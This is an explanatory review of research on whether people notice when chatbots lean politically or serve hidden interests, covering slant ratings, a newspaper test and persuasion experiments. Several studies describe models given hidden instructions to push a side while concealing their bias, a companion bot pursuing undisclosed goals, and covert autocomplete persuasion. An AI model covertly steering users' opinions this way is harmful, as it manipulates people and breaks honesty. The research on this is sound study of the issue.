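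Nyilasy and colleagues told 299 people that a bank paid its executives according to profit and had put either an AI or a person in charge of ethical compliance. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the AI's ulterior motives at 3.0 and the person's at 4.4 (d = 0.89). They also rated the bank's arrangement more highly and were more willing to become customers if it used the AI. The bank had the same reason to cheat in both cases, and presumably it controlled the AI at least as closely as it controlled an employee. Some participants seem to have trusted the bank more because they thought the AI itself was not greedy.

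People thought better of the AI than of the human at first, but they lost most of that good opinion once they had evidence against the AI. In a later experiment with 601 people, one group read that the compliance agent, whether AI or human, had previously put financial gain above ethical guidelines. The AI's score for ulterior motives rose from 2.9 to 4.8, and the human's from 3.6 to 5.3. Willingness to buy fell by about 1.4 points for the AI and 1.3 for the human.

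In the most direct test, reported in *People Perceive More Phantom Costs From Autonomous Agents* (Lebrun, Bartneck and colleagues, 2025), 855 Americans imagined buying a used car worth $30,000. The seller was either a man named Tim or a robot named Salesbot, and the price was either $29,900 or a suspiciously low $5,000. Participants then rated separately whether the seller and the dealership's manager had a "hidden agenda".

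Participants rated the robot, Salesbot, as much less self-interested than Tim (2.8 against 5.3 on a seven-point scale). If they had shifted their suspicion from the robot to the human in charge, they should have been more suspicious of Salesbot's manager than of Tim's. But they were about equally suspicious of the two managers at the ordinary price, and almost half a point less suspicious of Salesbot's manager at the low price of $5,000. The low price raised suspicion of Salesbot's manager by half a point and of Tim's by 1.1 points.

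Participants also read either that the seller set prices independently or that the manager had to agree to them. They were more suspicious of the manager when Tim needed the manager's agreement, but it made almost no difference when Salesbot did, perhaps because people assumed that a manager directs a robot in any case. Describing the robot as independent made it seem more self-interested, by about 0.9 points, so people may well become less charitable towards chatbots that act more on their own.

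The odds of buying the $5,000 car were 2.25 times as high with the robot as with Tim. No one was spending real money, and some participants may have thought that the robot had mispriced the car and that they should buy it before someone noticed. That would explain both the low suspicion and the eagerness to buy, even if participants had no belief about whose interests the robot served.

Lebrun and colleagues also made the boss unusually visible by naming him (Steve) in the story and saying what he controls. ChatGPT's users aren't told about a boss, so they have less to remind them that someone else may have an interest in the answer. Advertisers are even less visible, and none of these experiments included one. A user could suspect that the chatbot's maker wants to keep people talking and never consider that another company had paid for a mention.

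### Chatbots that seem to want something

Since 2025, researchers have asked people about chatbots directly, and the answers vary more than the machine heuristic would suggest. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of how chatbots should apologise, most participants described chatbots in mechanistic terms, and one called them "nothing more than an elaborate set of code". On responsibility, 31% attributed control to humans (developers and users). But people who hold developers responsible for a chatbot's mistakes don't necessarily think developers use it to serve their own interests.

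Longer contact can make a chatbot seem to have aims of its own. Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, built a companion chatbot called Day and gave it a goal for each conversation. For a month, 22 adults chatted with it without knowing about the goals. One of them said, "It has a mind of its own." When Day kept asking about their feelings, some felt pushed. When it said it was bored and changed the subject, participants thought it was deliberately taking over the conversation.

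These participants noticed steering, in a sense, but attributed it to Day, although the goals were the researchers' own. In interviews afterwards, the researchers revealed Day's goals and strategies and the profiles it kept of its users. Some participants felt empowered by this, while others were disenchanted, as if they had seen a puppet's strings. This suggests that the disenchanted participants hadn't thought much about who was controlling Day.

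So a user can overlook the maker either by assuming that the machine has no aims or by mistaking the maker's aims for the machine's own. The second mistake may not be rare, since Yun and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which one in five US adults believed that some AI systems were already sentient. But Day, which had a personality and talked about being bored, gave people much more reason to imagine a mind than a chatbot listing laptops does.

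## How Americans rate the political slant of chatbot answers

In most of the experiments on machines and motives, people judged a machine from a short description, but researchers have to show people actual chatbot answers to learn whether they see a political lean in them. Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford University did this and released their results in May 2025. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 10,007 Americans made 180,126 assessments of answers from 24 AI models on 30 political topics.

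The three political scientists measured perceived slant, the political lean that readers see in an answer. Other researchers had given the models political quizzes, but Hall objected that people don't use chatbots that way. At a Hoover Institution conference in March 2025, Westwood called political neutrality "a moving target" and presented evidence that people's ratings of slant vary with their own ideology and with the topic.

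### From single judgements to a score

Each question gave two options. One asked whether the United States should enact additional tariffs, and another asked whether the federal minimum wage should rise significantly or stay where it is (Shibu, 2025, *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models*). Respondents saw the answers in pairs, without the models' names. They said which answer was more biased, or that both or neither were biased, and then gave the direction of the bias, as Grimmer explains in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*.

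The totals work out to exactly 18 assessments per respondent. If these were spread evenly, each model received about 250 on each question.

The researchers then averaged the judgements into a score, which is negative if readers saw a lean towards the Democrats and positive if they saw one towards the Republicans. OpenAI's o3 scored −0.17 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.02. The simplest way to build such a score is to count each "leans left" as −1, each "leans right" as +1 and each "not slanted" as 0. Suppose that 100 people judge an answer this way, and 37 say left, 20 say right and 43 see no slant:

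(20 − 37) / 100 = −0.17

The score would be the same if 17 people said left and the other 83 saw no slant. An average therefore doesn't show how many people saw a slant, and a score near zero can mean either that few did or that those who did disagreed about its direction.

In a study this large, even a very small slant can also produce a statistically significant score. With 250 judgements divided as in the example, the margin of error is about 0.09. Over all 30 questions, a model has some 7,500 judgements, and the margin shrinks to about 0.02. When the researchers call a model "significantly" left-leaning, they mean that chance is an unlikely explanation for the score, though the lean may be slight.

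### Three answers on the death penalty

One question was whether the United States should abolish or keep the death penalty. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes an answer from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The answer favoured abolition on the grounds that execution gives people no second chance and that abolition "promotes fairness". It didn't mention victims' families or the possibility that the death penalty deters murder. Readers rated the answer as left-leaning.

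An answer from a Google model gave strong arguments for both sides and concluded that "there is no widespread consensus on this issue". Hall's *AI's Political Architecture*, an essay about the study, uses Google's Gemini as the example of a neutral score on this question and reports that readers saw the answer from Amazon's Nova as fairly right-slanted.

Alibaba's model could have slanted its answer just by leaving out the other side's arguments, without getting any facts wrong. A reader may not notice that an answer omits the victims' families until another answer mentions them, and respondents in this study always saw another answer beside the first.

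### Which models looked slanted, and to whom

Respondents saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. They saw o3 as left-leaning on 27 questions and neutral on the other three. They saw no slant in Gemini 2.5 Pro on 21 questions, a left lean on six and a right lean on three.

Hall and his colleagues later published ratings from a new run in late summer 2025, and the order had changed:

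| | May 2025 release | Late summer 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What they ranked | 24 models, grouped by company | The major models of the time |
| Most left-leaning | OpenAI, followed by xAI | xAI's Grok |
| Closest to neutral | Google and DeepSeek | Google's Gemini |
| Democrats saw a left lean in | 7 of 8 companies | 3 of 5 models |

In May, the perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's. Grok's move to the top might reflect a real change in Grok, but it could also be due to how the models were grouped. Each company's score in May was an average over several models, which could have hidden one very slanted model among milder ones.

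Respondents saw a left lean in Grok's answers, which is surprising because its owner, Elon Musk, is known for attacking "woke" AI. A user who knew this would probably expect Grok to lean right, but respondents didn't know which answers were Grok's, so that expectation couldn't affect their ratings.

Both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-wing slant in the answers, though Democrats saw less of it. The Democrats' ratings are more telling because people usually find it easier to spot a slant against their own side. Democrats who call an answer left-leaning are therefore unlikely to say so out of partisan grievance.

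Harrison reports that Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven, but that readers' average ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. Democrats must therefore have seen a left slant in at least one of these two companies' models. These results are easiest to reconcile if some of the slants that Republicans and Democrats saw were very small.

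### Asking the models to be neutral

The researchers also instructed the models to take a neutral stance and had people rate the new answers, which used more words such as "complex", "balance" and "sides". Respondents saw less slant in these answers, rated their quality higher, and said they would be more likely to trust them. The instruction reduced perceived slant most among Republicans, who also became modestly more interested in using the models in future.

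This is a proper experiment, because the researchers changed the answers themselves. However, the instruction changed the tone as well as the balance, and readers may have been responding to either. A model could call an issue complex but still give three good arguments for one side and a weak one for the other, and readers might well rate that answer as neutral. The interest in future use was also self-reported, and nobody checked whether any Republicans went on to use the models more.

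In a separate comparison of all the ratings, Hall grouped answers by whether readers saw them as slanted towards Democrats, slanted towards Republicans, or not slanted. Democrats and Republicans each rated answers slanted towards their own party higher than members of the other party did. But Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to unslanted answers. Hall concludes that Americans don't, on the whole, want a chatbot that echoes their politics.

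Users may prefer neutral answers, but the comparison is weaker evidence of this than the experiment. People tend to regard their own views as common sense, so a Republican and a Democrat may each call a different answer fair and good because they agree with it. Both would then appear to prefer neutrality when they prefer agreement. The experiment avoids much of this problem because it raised the ratings by changing what people read.

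### When a fact looks like a slant

Hall warns that people may see an accurate answer as biased and an inaccurate one as neutral, and that even a tone of "I'll just tell you facts" might come across as bias. Hall thinks some matters of fact or principle may have to outweigh readers' perceptions.

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall don't think this explains their own results. They chose topics that depend more on values than on facts, and people in both parties saw slant in the answers. Their argument is convincing for the death penalty, since people can agree on the facts and still disagree about it. It is less convincing for tariffs or for whether Russia is an ally, which were also among the 30 topics. A model that reports economists' usual objections to tariffs is summarising evidence, but many readers in 2025 would have taken that as criticism of President Trump.

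### What people presumed before they read

The study doesn't show what respondents believed about chatbots before they took part. Based on the Noble poll, at least a third of voters appear to regard AI as politically neutral. Some of the 10,007 respondents presumably shared that belief and then repeatedly rated answers as left-leaning. The researchers would have had to ask about the belief before and after respondents read the answers to find out whether reading them changed it.

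Being asked "which one of these is more biased?" prompted respondents to look for bias and may have made some of them suspicious. But suspicion alone wouldn't make the average rating lean left, because people who saw bias everywhere and guessed its direction would say "left" and "right" about equally often.

Averaging people's ratings would not remove the effect of a stereotype they share. If most Americans expect software from California to be liberal, they may read liberalism into an answer that has none. But the same respondents rated Gemini as close to neutral and Nova's death penalty answer as right-leaning without knowing which model had written what, so they must have been reacting at least partly to the text. Researchers could measure the stereotype's effect by showing people identical answers and telling half of them that a person wrote the text.

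Unlike the raters, ordinary users see one answer, nobody asks them to grade it, and they usually want to know something other than whether it is fair. These ratings don't measure whether users notice a slant under those conditions.

The ratings also don't show what motive people saw behind the slant. Someone who finds an answer left-wing may blame the company, its engineers or the training text, or may not have thought about it. The researchers told Fox Business that they were studying how the models look to users, "not assess[ing] the motivations of AI companies". None of the 30 questions was about a product, so the study doesn't cover commercial neutrality.

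In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (2026), participants used fact-checking chatbots that researchers had built to lean left or right, and most perceived the lean correctly. They also rated chatbots from the opposing side as further from their own politics than chatbots from their own side, but the difference was moderate and the ratings overlapped a good deal.

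### The Washington Post's test

Companies have since replaced the models that Americans rated in 2025. In June 2026 the *Washington Post* put political questions to six newer ones and sorted the answers by whether they contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning arguments, or both. Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026) gives the full results for four of them:

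| Company | Left only | Both sides | Right only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 80% | 17% | 3% |
| Anthropic | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| xAI | 40% | 27% | 33% |
| Google | 7% | 93% | 0% |

The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that left-only answers made up 70% of those from DeepSeek's V4 Pro and half of those from Arya, a chatbot that the right-wing platform Gab advertises as conservative.

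OpenAI and Google were at opposite ends, as in the May 2025 ratings. DeepSeek, which readers had seen as close to neutral, was second from the left. But the two rankings measure different things, since the *Post* sorted arguments rather than asking a sample of the public how they perceived the answers.

The test was also small. OpenAI's model gave one right-only answer, which made up 3% of its total, so each model must have answered about 30 questions. Grok's 40% against 33% is then 12 answers against 10, a gap that two different answers could have closed.

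A larger problem is that the *Post* told the models to write no more than 30 words, at a ninth-grade reading level. It is hard to present both sides of the death penalty in 30 words. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, describes a repeat of the test on two of the models with the restrictions removed one after another. The last row also leaves out questions on which one of the two positions has little support even within its own party, such as whether the United States should conquer new territory for resources. These are the shares of left-only answers:

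| Version of the test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The *Post*'s published result | 80% | 43% |
| No word limit | 62% | 17% |
| No instructions on style or length | 34% | 9% |
| Fringe questions also left out | 16% | 0% |

Most of the one-sidedness came from how the *Post* set up the test. Even the instruction "Do not give the essay a title" seemed to matter, perhaps because the word "essay" invites an argument for one side.

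On the last version of the test, 73% of GPT-5.5's answers still favoured the left-leaning side at least a little, although most seriously considered the other side. The share for Claude was 30%. Counting how many answers present both sides can therefore understate slant as well as exaggerate it.

AI models did the scoring in this repeat, with some checks by hand. Hall objects to letting AI companies' own models judge bias, partly because their judgments often differ from those of ordinary Americans. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), three AI judges and three people rated the slant of the same 100 answers. The correlation between the two groups' average scores was 0.63, which means the AI scores account for only about 40% of the variation in the human ones. The three people were volunteers from the researchers' own lab, so their ratings may not match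 the public's either.

### Forced choices and personal accounts

By the autumn of 2026, Grok looked quite different from the model that readers had placed furthest left a year earlier. The design studio Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races, telling them to name one candidate without hedging. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), Grok chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT chose the Democrat in 97%. If Americans rated the current models, they might well put Grok on the right.

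However, few users would see answers like these. OpenAI replied that Convovo had used a developer interface, which doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) supports this. In the study, 160 American ChatGPT users asked election questions in their own accounts just before the midterms. Only two of the 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate outright.

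Each participant asked the questions twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations switched on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, who didn't know which answers were personalised, rated their slant from −3 to +3. With memory on, the answers moved slightly towards the user's own party, mostly through what they emphasised. The results are preliminary, and the shift was only about a tenth of a standard deviation. Few readers would notice so small a difference even if they compared both answers, and a user at home sees only the personalised one.

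## Whether users notice a chatbot that leans to one side

The Americans who rated chatbots' political answers in 2025 knew they were looking for bias. A more realistic test gives people a task and asks about bias only afterwards. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) did this with 299 Americans, 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats.

Each participant talked to one of three versions of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old. The researchers added a hidden instruction to every message, telling the model to respond as "a radical left US Democrat", "a radical right US Republican" or "a neutral US citizen". The instruction also told the model to avoid words that would reveal its political leaning. The researchers had also tried "far right", but chose "radical" partly because it hid the bias better. Participants knew that they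 were talking to an AI, but not that it might be biased.

### Obscure policies and a city budget

In one task, participants gave their opinions on two policies that few people have thought about. One was a policy conservatives usually support, either covenant marriage (a marriage licence that makes divorce harder) or a foreign policy of acting without regard to other countries. The other was a policy liberals usually support, either zoning for multifamily housing or the Lacey Act of 1900, a law against trafficking in wildlife and plants. Participants then sent the chatbot at least three messages about each policy and gave their opinions again. About 81% began by asking what the policy was.

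The table shows how the slanted chatbots changed opinions compared with the neutral one. Negative numbers are shifts to the left, positive numbers shifts to the right, and an asterisk marks a shift unlikely to be due to chance. The numbers are regression coefficients, not points on the opinion scale, so they are useful mainly for comparing cells.

| Policy | Participants | Liberal chatbot | Conservative chatbot |
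|---|---|---|---|
| Usually conservative | Democrats | −0.85* | +0.98* |
| Usually conservative | Republicans | −0.79* | +0.19 |
| Usually liberal | Democrats | +0.01 | +1.44* |
| Usually liberal | Republicans | +0.20 | +1.42* |

The liberal chatbot had no clear effect on support for the liberal policies, probably because the neutral chatbot had already increased support for them among people in both parties. The conservative chatbot changed Democrats' views on both kinds of policy.

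In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing leftover money among public safety, veterans, schools and welfare. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the chatbot, and submitted a final version. Democrats who used the conservative chatbot cut schools by an average of 5.7 percentage points and welfare by 2.7, and gave the money to veterans (+5.5) and public safety (+3.0). Republicans who used the liberal chatbot did the reverse, adding 5.0 points to schools and 3.4 to welfare while cutting public safety by 6.6 and veterans by 1.8. Both groups moved about 8.4% of the budget after a short conversation. The budget was hypothetical, which makes it easier to be flexible.

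One Democrat began by giving schools 30% and veterans 20%. When the chatbot argued for veterans and public safety, the participant objected that schools were "already so underfunded" and asked for more reasons. After hearing them, the participant agreed that veterans deserve special care and moved 10 points from schools to veterans.

### How many noticed the bias

After both tasks, the researchers asked whether the AI models had seemed "biased in any way". Of the 188 people who had used a slanted chatbot, 54% answered "likely yes" or "definitely yes", and the share was the same in both parties.

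Some people would have said yes regardless. From the group sizes in the paper's appendix, one can work out that about 17 of the 111 people with the neutral chatbot (15%) also called it biased. Correcting for these false alarms gives:

(54 − 15) / (100 − 15) ≈ 46%

A little under half of the users noticed some bias. This figure probably overstates how many recognized the chatbot's actual slant, because the question mentioned bias and any kind of bias counted. A Democrat who thought the conservative chatbot leaned left would count as having noticed. These chatbots also played the role of radicals, and a commercial chatbot's slant would presumably be milder and harder to spot.

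### Did noticing help?

Fisher and colleagues found that the chatbots influenced people who noticed the bias about as much as those who didn't. The chatbots seemed to have slightly less influence on people who said they knew more about AI than the general public. Both results are correlational, since the researchers didn't randomly assign anyone to notice bias or to know about AI. The causation could also run the other way, because being persuaded by a chatbot may lead someone to consider it fair.

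A bigger problem is that the researchers' test could miss resistance among people who noticed the bias. They added a single term to their regression for noticing, which measures whether noticers moved further left or right than other people who used the same version of the chatbot. But a person who resists a liberal chatbot ends up further right than one who gives in, and a person who resists a conservative chatbot ends up further left. If noticers resisted both, the two differences would largely cancel out and the term would be close to zero, which is what the researchers found. Their result is therefore compatible with noticers resisting quite a lot. A better test would measure the chatbots' effect separately among noticers and everyone else, but this would need more people, and the researchers themselves warn that their sample may have been too small.

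The evidence that knowing about AI protects people is thin and has the same weakness. Only one of the four tests on opinions gave a clear result. In that test, Democrats who said they knew more about AI moved further left on the conservative policies. This doesn't show that they resisted the chatbots, and the estimated effects of the two slanted versions hardly changed when the researchers took AI knowledge into account. These Democrats were also about six years younger on average than the others.

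### Writing assistants with opinions

A slant may be harder to notice when an AI suggests it as the continuation of the user's own sentence. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About two thirds had a writing assistant that used GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, and the control group wrote without one. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. When a writer paused for three quarters of a second, the assistant suggested how to continue, and the writer could accept the suggestion word by word.

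Writers with a slanted assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for its side. Laziness doesn't fully explain this, since they wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The assistant that was critical of social media moved opinion by a similar amount in the other direction.

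The researchers also asked writers whether the suggestions had been "reasonable and balanced". Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant said no. Among those who disagreed with it, 30% said no, but more than half called the suggestions balanced. People evidently find it easier to see a slant against their own opinion, as Democrats and Republicans did when they rated chatbots' answers. However, the researchers asked writers for their original opinions only at the end, when the assistant had already slightly influenced what they reported.

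Writers were even less likely to notice a change in their own views. About 20% of those who disagreed with the assistant thought it had inspired or changed their argument, compared with 34% of those who agreed.

### A warning before and an explanation after

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and four colleagues published a larger follow-up in *Science Advances* in March 2026. It included two experiments with 2,582 participants in total (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*).

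In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some had an assistant with a hidden instruction to favour the tests, and others read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing without help. Compared with people who wrote unaided, those with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of its suggestions. The list had less effect, so the arguments alone can't explain the whole shift.

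Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that roughly three quarters of the participants who had an AI assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

The second experiment tested whether telling people about the bias would reduce its effect on their opinions. The researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people and some weeks later had them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. They warned some writers about the bias before the task and debriefed others immediately after it. Neither the warning nor the debriefing reduced the shift in opinion. "Nothing helped," team member Mor Naaman of Cornell University said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

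The effect of the warning probably depends on its wording. Naaman says the team told people that the AI would be biased, while Science News compares the message to ChatGPT's notice that it "can make mistakes". A writer told only that an assistant may be wrong or biased doesn't know which way to correct. More specific messages may work better. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), short messages implying that ChatGPT favoured the other party reduced its success at correcting people's beliefs by 28%.

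The experiment also doesn't prove that the warning had no effect. If the shift was again about half a point, a 28% reduction would be only 0.14 points. An experiment with 1,097 people, spread over several groups and four topics, could easily fail to detect a difference that small.

Williams-Ceci suggests several reasons why writing with a biased assistant might shift people's opinions. People may work out what they think partly from what they have just written, or adjust their opinion to match their essay. Writing one side's arguments may also make those arguments easier to recall. The experiments weren't designed to test which of these explanations is right, but under any of them the writer may come to see the opinion as their own. That might also be why the debriefing failed, since learning that the assistant was biased would give the writer no obvious reason to drop the opinion.

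### A slant that nobody asked for

In all these experiments, the researchers told the models to take a side. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) also tested a model without that instruction in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*. In their preregistered experiment, 1,912 Americans read about a 1919 general strike in Seattle and student protests in 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. Some read summaries from Wikipedia. Others read summaries by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers had asked either to write as a historian and teacher, with no political framing specified, or to frame the events in a liberal or conservative way. All the summaries were factually accurate.

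Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal):

| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 |

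GPT-4o's default summaries moved opinion about half as far as the deliberately liberal ones. This effect is small. A randomly chosen reader of the default summaries would give more liberal answers than a randomly chosen reader of Wikipedia about 54% of the time.

GPT-4o's default summaries led to more liberal opinions than Wikipedia's did, but this effect is less certain than that of the liberal framing, which appeared among liberals, moderates and conservatives alike. The default summaries had no significant effect within any of these three groups. Effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but a further analysis moderately supported the absence of an effect in each group, which is hard to reconcile with an effect overall. The experiment also compared GPT-4o only with Wikipedia, so either source could be further from neutral.

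In Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), Karell calls the effects modest but says they "could compound" for people who often ask chatbots for facts. That is possible, but the experiment measured opinions right after a single reading. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a field experiment on deliberate covert persuasion, gives some reason to doubt it.

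Shu and colleagues do not report whether readers noticed a slant, and probably few could have. An accurate summary contains no false statements to catch, and a reader who has never heard of the Seattle strike doesn't know what a different historian would have emphasised. The people who rated chatbots' political answers at least had a second answer for comparison.

### Failing to notice, and noticing without resisting

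The studies that did measure noticing got quite different results:

| Study | What counted as noticing | Share who noticed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher and colleagues | Calling the AI biased "in any way" | 54% | About 15% |
| Jakesch and colleagues, assistant shared the writer's opinion | Denying that it was "reasonable and balanced" | 10% | Not measured |
| Jakesch and colleagues, assistant opposed the writer's opinion | Denying that it was "reasonable and balanced" | 30% | Not measured |
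| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Denying that it was "reasonable and balanced" | At most about 25% | Not measured |

Much of the gap could come from differences in the questions. The question about bias may have prompted some suspicion, whereas people tend to agree with a statement such as "the suggestions were balanced", especially if they found the suggestions reasonable. The writing-assistant studies have no false-alarm rate because their control groups had no assistant to judge. The eight-week field experiment is better designed here because a control group rated the bias of the same assistant without being exposed to its persuasion.

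Many people fail to notice when researchers have deliberately slanted a chatbot, whichever question is used to measure this. Most people also missed commercial steering when they shopped for a book with a chatbot told to promote some titles.

It is harder to show that people notice a slant and are moved by it anyway. Researchers randomly chose which writers to warn about the bias, and the warning failed to protect them. But a warned writer might have found the suggestions sensible, decided that the warning was wrong or didn't apply, and so never noticed the bias. The debriefing provides stronger evidence, because researchers told people outright that the suggestions they had just seen were biased, and their opinions still didn't shift back.

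Something similar happens with AI summaries shown beside user reviews. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants said they trusted the reviews more and sided with them when the two conflicted. But they underestimated the influence of the summaries, which were the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked them that way. Participants were already sceptical of the summaries, so a warning to be sceptical would have added little.

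People who are persuaded by a source they know is biased aren't always making a mistake. The Democrat who gave more money to veterans had objected to the chatbot's priorities and then heard arguments that seemed good, and a good argument is no worse for coming from a biased chatbot. But the chatbot was unlikely to give an equally good argument for schools without being asked.

Some people resist a chatbot that leans to one side. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 336 Americans discuss defence spending with a neutral chatbot or with one that argued for more or less of it. All the chatbots used the same facts. On average, people moved towards the position their chatbot argued for. But a third of the conservatives who talked to the chatbot favouring cuts became more attached to their original position,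 as did over half of the liberals who talked to the one favouring increases. Some of them might have done so after talking to the neutral chatbot as well. The researchers also had to leave out 178 of their 514 recruits, many of whom may have quit because the chatbot annoyed them.

The topic may explain why these people resisted more than Fisher's participants did. Most Americans have an opinion on defence spending, but very few have one on the Lacey Act. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) fits this explanation. In that experiment, slanted AI search results strongly affected attitudes to ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference, but had less effect on people who had already heard of it.

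The slanted results had more effect on people who believed in the machine heuristic, the presumption that machines are objective. This would make sense if they saw less need to discount what they read. Surprisingly, people who trusted AI more were less susceptible. Participants already held these beliefs, so neither result shows that changing a belief would change how much a slanted answer influences someone.

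## Telling users that a chatbot is biased against their party

To find out whether users' beliefs about a chatbot's neutrality affect how much the chatbot persuades them, researchers have to change those beliefs. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) told a random half of their respondents that ChatGPT was biased against the party they felt closer to.

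The 2,144 respondents were Americans on Prolific who held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject. For example, some thought that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing, that tax cuts pay for themselves, or that every immigrant who takes a job leaves one fewer for a citizen. Ninety-three percent of the people the researchers first surveyed held at least one of the six beliefs.

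Respondents chose between a misconception and a statement closer to economists' consensus, then rated their agreement with their choice from 0 to 4. They discussed one of their misconceptions with ChatGPT (GPT-4.1) over three rounds and then answered the same questions again. ChatGPT had instructions to persuade them of the economists' view without making up evidence. This aim was not partisan, and none of the messages mentioned it.

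### What the messages said

A quarter of respondents saw only a waiting screen before the conversation. The rest read one of three messages:

- A general warning, which explained that no AI system is perfectly neutral on every topic. It advised people to treat the answers as "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth".
- A light partisan message about training data. Republicans read that ChatGPT had learned from a lot of left-leaning material, such as mainstream media and academic sources, and might be subtly biased against conservative positions. Democrats read the reverse, with cable news, X and conservative websites as the sources.
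- A strong partisan message, which added the politics of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Republicans read that Altman once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and gave $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, and saw a photo of Altman with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. Democrats read about Altman's $1 million gift to Trump's inaugural fund and saw a photo of Altman with Trump.

The photos and the facts about Altman were real, which was easier because he has given money to both sides. The claims about training data are harder to defend, since the researchers told members of one party that the data leaned left and members of the other that it leaned right. In the debriefing, they explained that research on the direction of such biases is still inconclusive.

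### How much less people changed their minds

The table shows how much average agreement with the misconception fell on the 0 to 4 scale. The figures for the general warning come from an estimate in an earlier version of the paper, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*.

| Message | Fall in agreement | Difference from no message | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
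| None | 1.20 | – | – |
| General warning | about 1.17 | 0.03 | 2% |
| Light partisan message | 0.93 | 0.27 | 23% |
| Strong partisan message | 0.86 | 0.34 | 28% |

The last column divides the difference by the fall in the group that saw no message. For the strong message:

(1.20 − 0.86) / 1.20 ≈ 28%

The margin of error runs from 16% to 40% for the strong message and from 9% to 35% for the light one. The difference between the two messages could easily be due to chance, so mentioning Altman's politics may have added nothing to the effect of the claim about training data.

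These percentages assume that persuasion caused the whole fall of 1.20 points, which is probably not quite right. The study selected people who agreed with a misconception, and every group discussed it with ChatGPT. Some people would have given a lower answer the second time without hearing any argument. If that accounts for 0.3 points, ChatGPT's arguments caused a fall of only 0.9 points, and the strong message removed 38% of their effect. The message would have removed half of the effect only if about 0.5 points of the fall would have happened anyway. That would require roughly one person in six to switch statements for no reason, which seems like a lot within a single survey.

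Among people who had strongly agreed with the misconception, 34.4% of those who saw no message ended up either not agreeing with it at all or choosing the economists' statement, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the strong message. Each of these people's agreement fell by at least 3 points, so the gap of 12.3 percentage points accounts for an average difference of about 0.37 points, roughly the message's entire effect. The message therefore seems to have worked mostly by preventing complete changes of mind, rather than by making everyone's shift a little smaller. However, the researchers scored anyone who switched statements as 0, even if they barely preferred the new one, so some of these people may only have been wavering.

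### Why the general warning did nothing

The general warning had an estimated effect close to zero, with a margin of error running from a 17% reduction in persuasion to a 12% increase. The two partisan messages clearly had a larger effect.

The warning was gentle, though, because it also told respondents that ChatGPT's training data represented "various perspectives and viewpoints", that its makers had designed it to give balanced answers, and that they were working to reduce bias. This could easily have made someone trust ChatGPT's neutrality more than before. The reassurance may have cancelled out the warning, so this is weak evidence that general warnings don't work. A blunter warning also failed to protect users of writing assistants, but they were writing one side's arguments themselves.

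### Arguing back

Respondents who had read the strong message wrote more to the chatbot and argued with it more than those who had read no message, so their distrust did not lead them to ignore it.

To measure how much respondents argued, the researchers had an AI model read the conversations two at a time and decide which respondent had pushed back more. Each of 2,010 conversations went through about 60 comparisons, and a statistical model turned the results into scores, as chess ratings are calculated from wins and losses. The researchers scored dismissiveness the same way and found little sign that the messages increased it. They consider that score less reliable, however, because few people were dismissive.

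People's arguing may be a result of their resistance rather than its cause, because someone who finds ChatGPT unconvincing for any reason will probably argue with it more.

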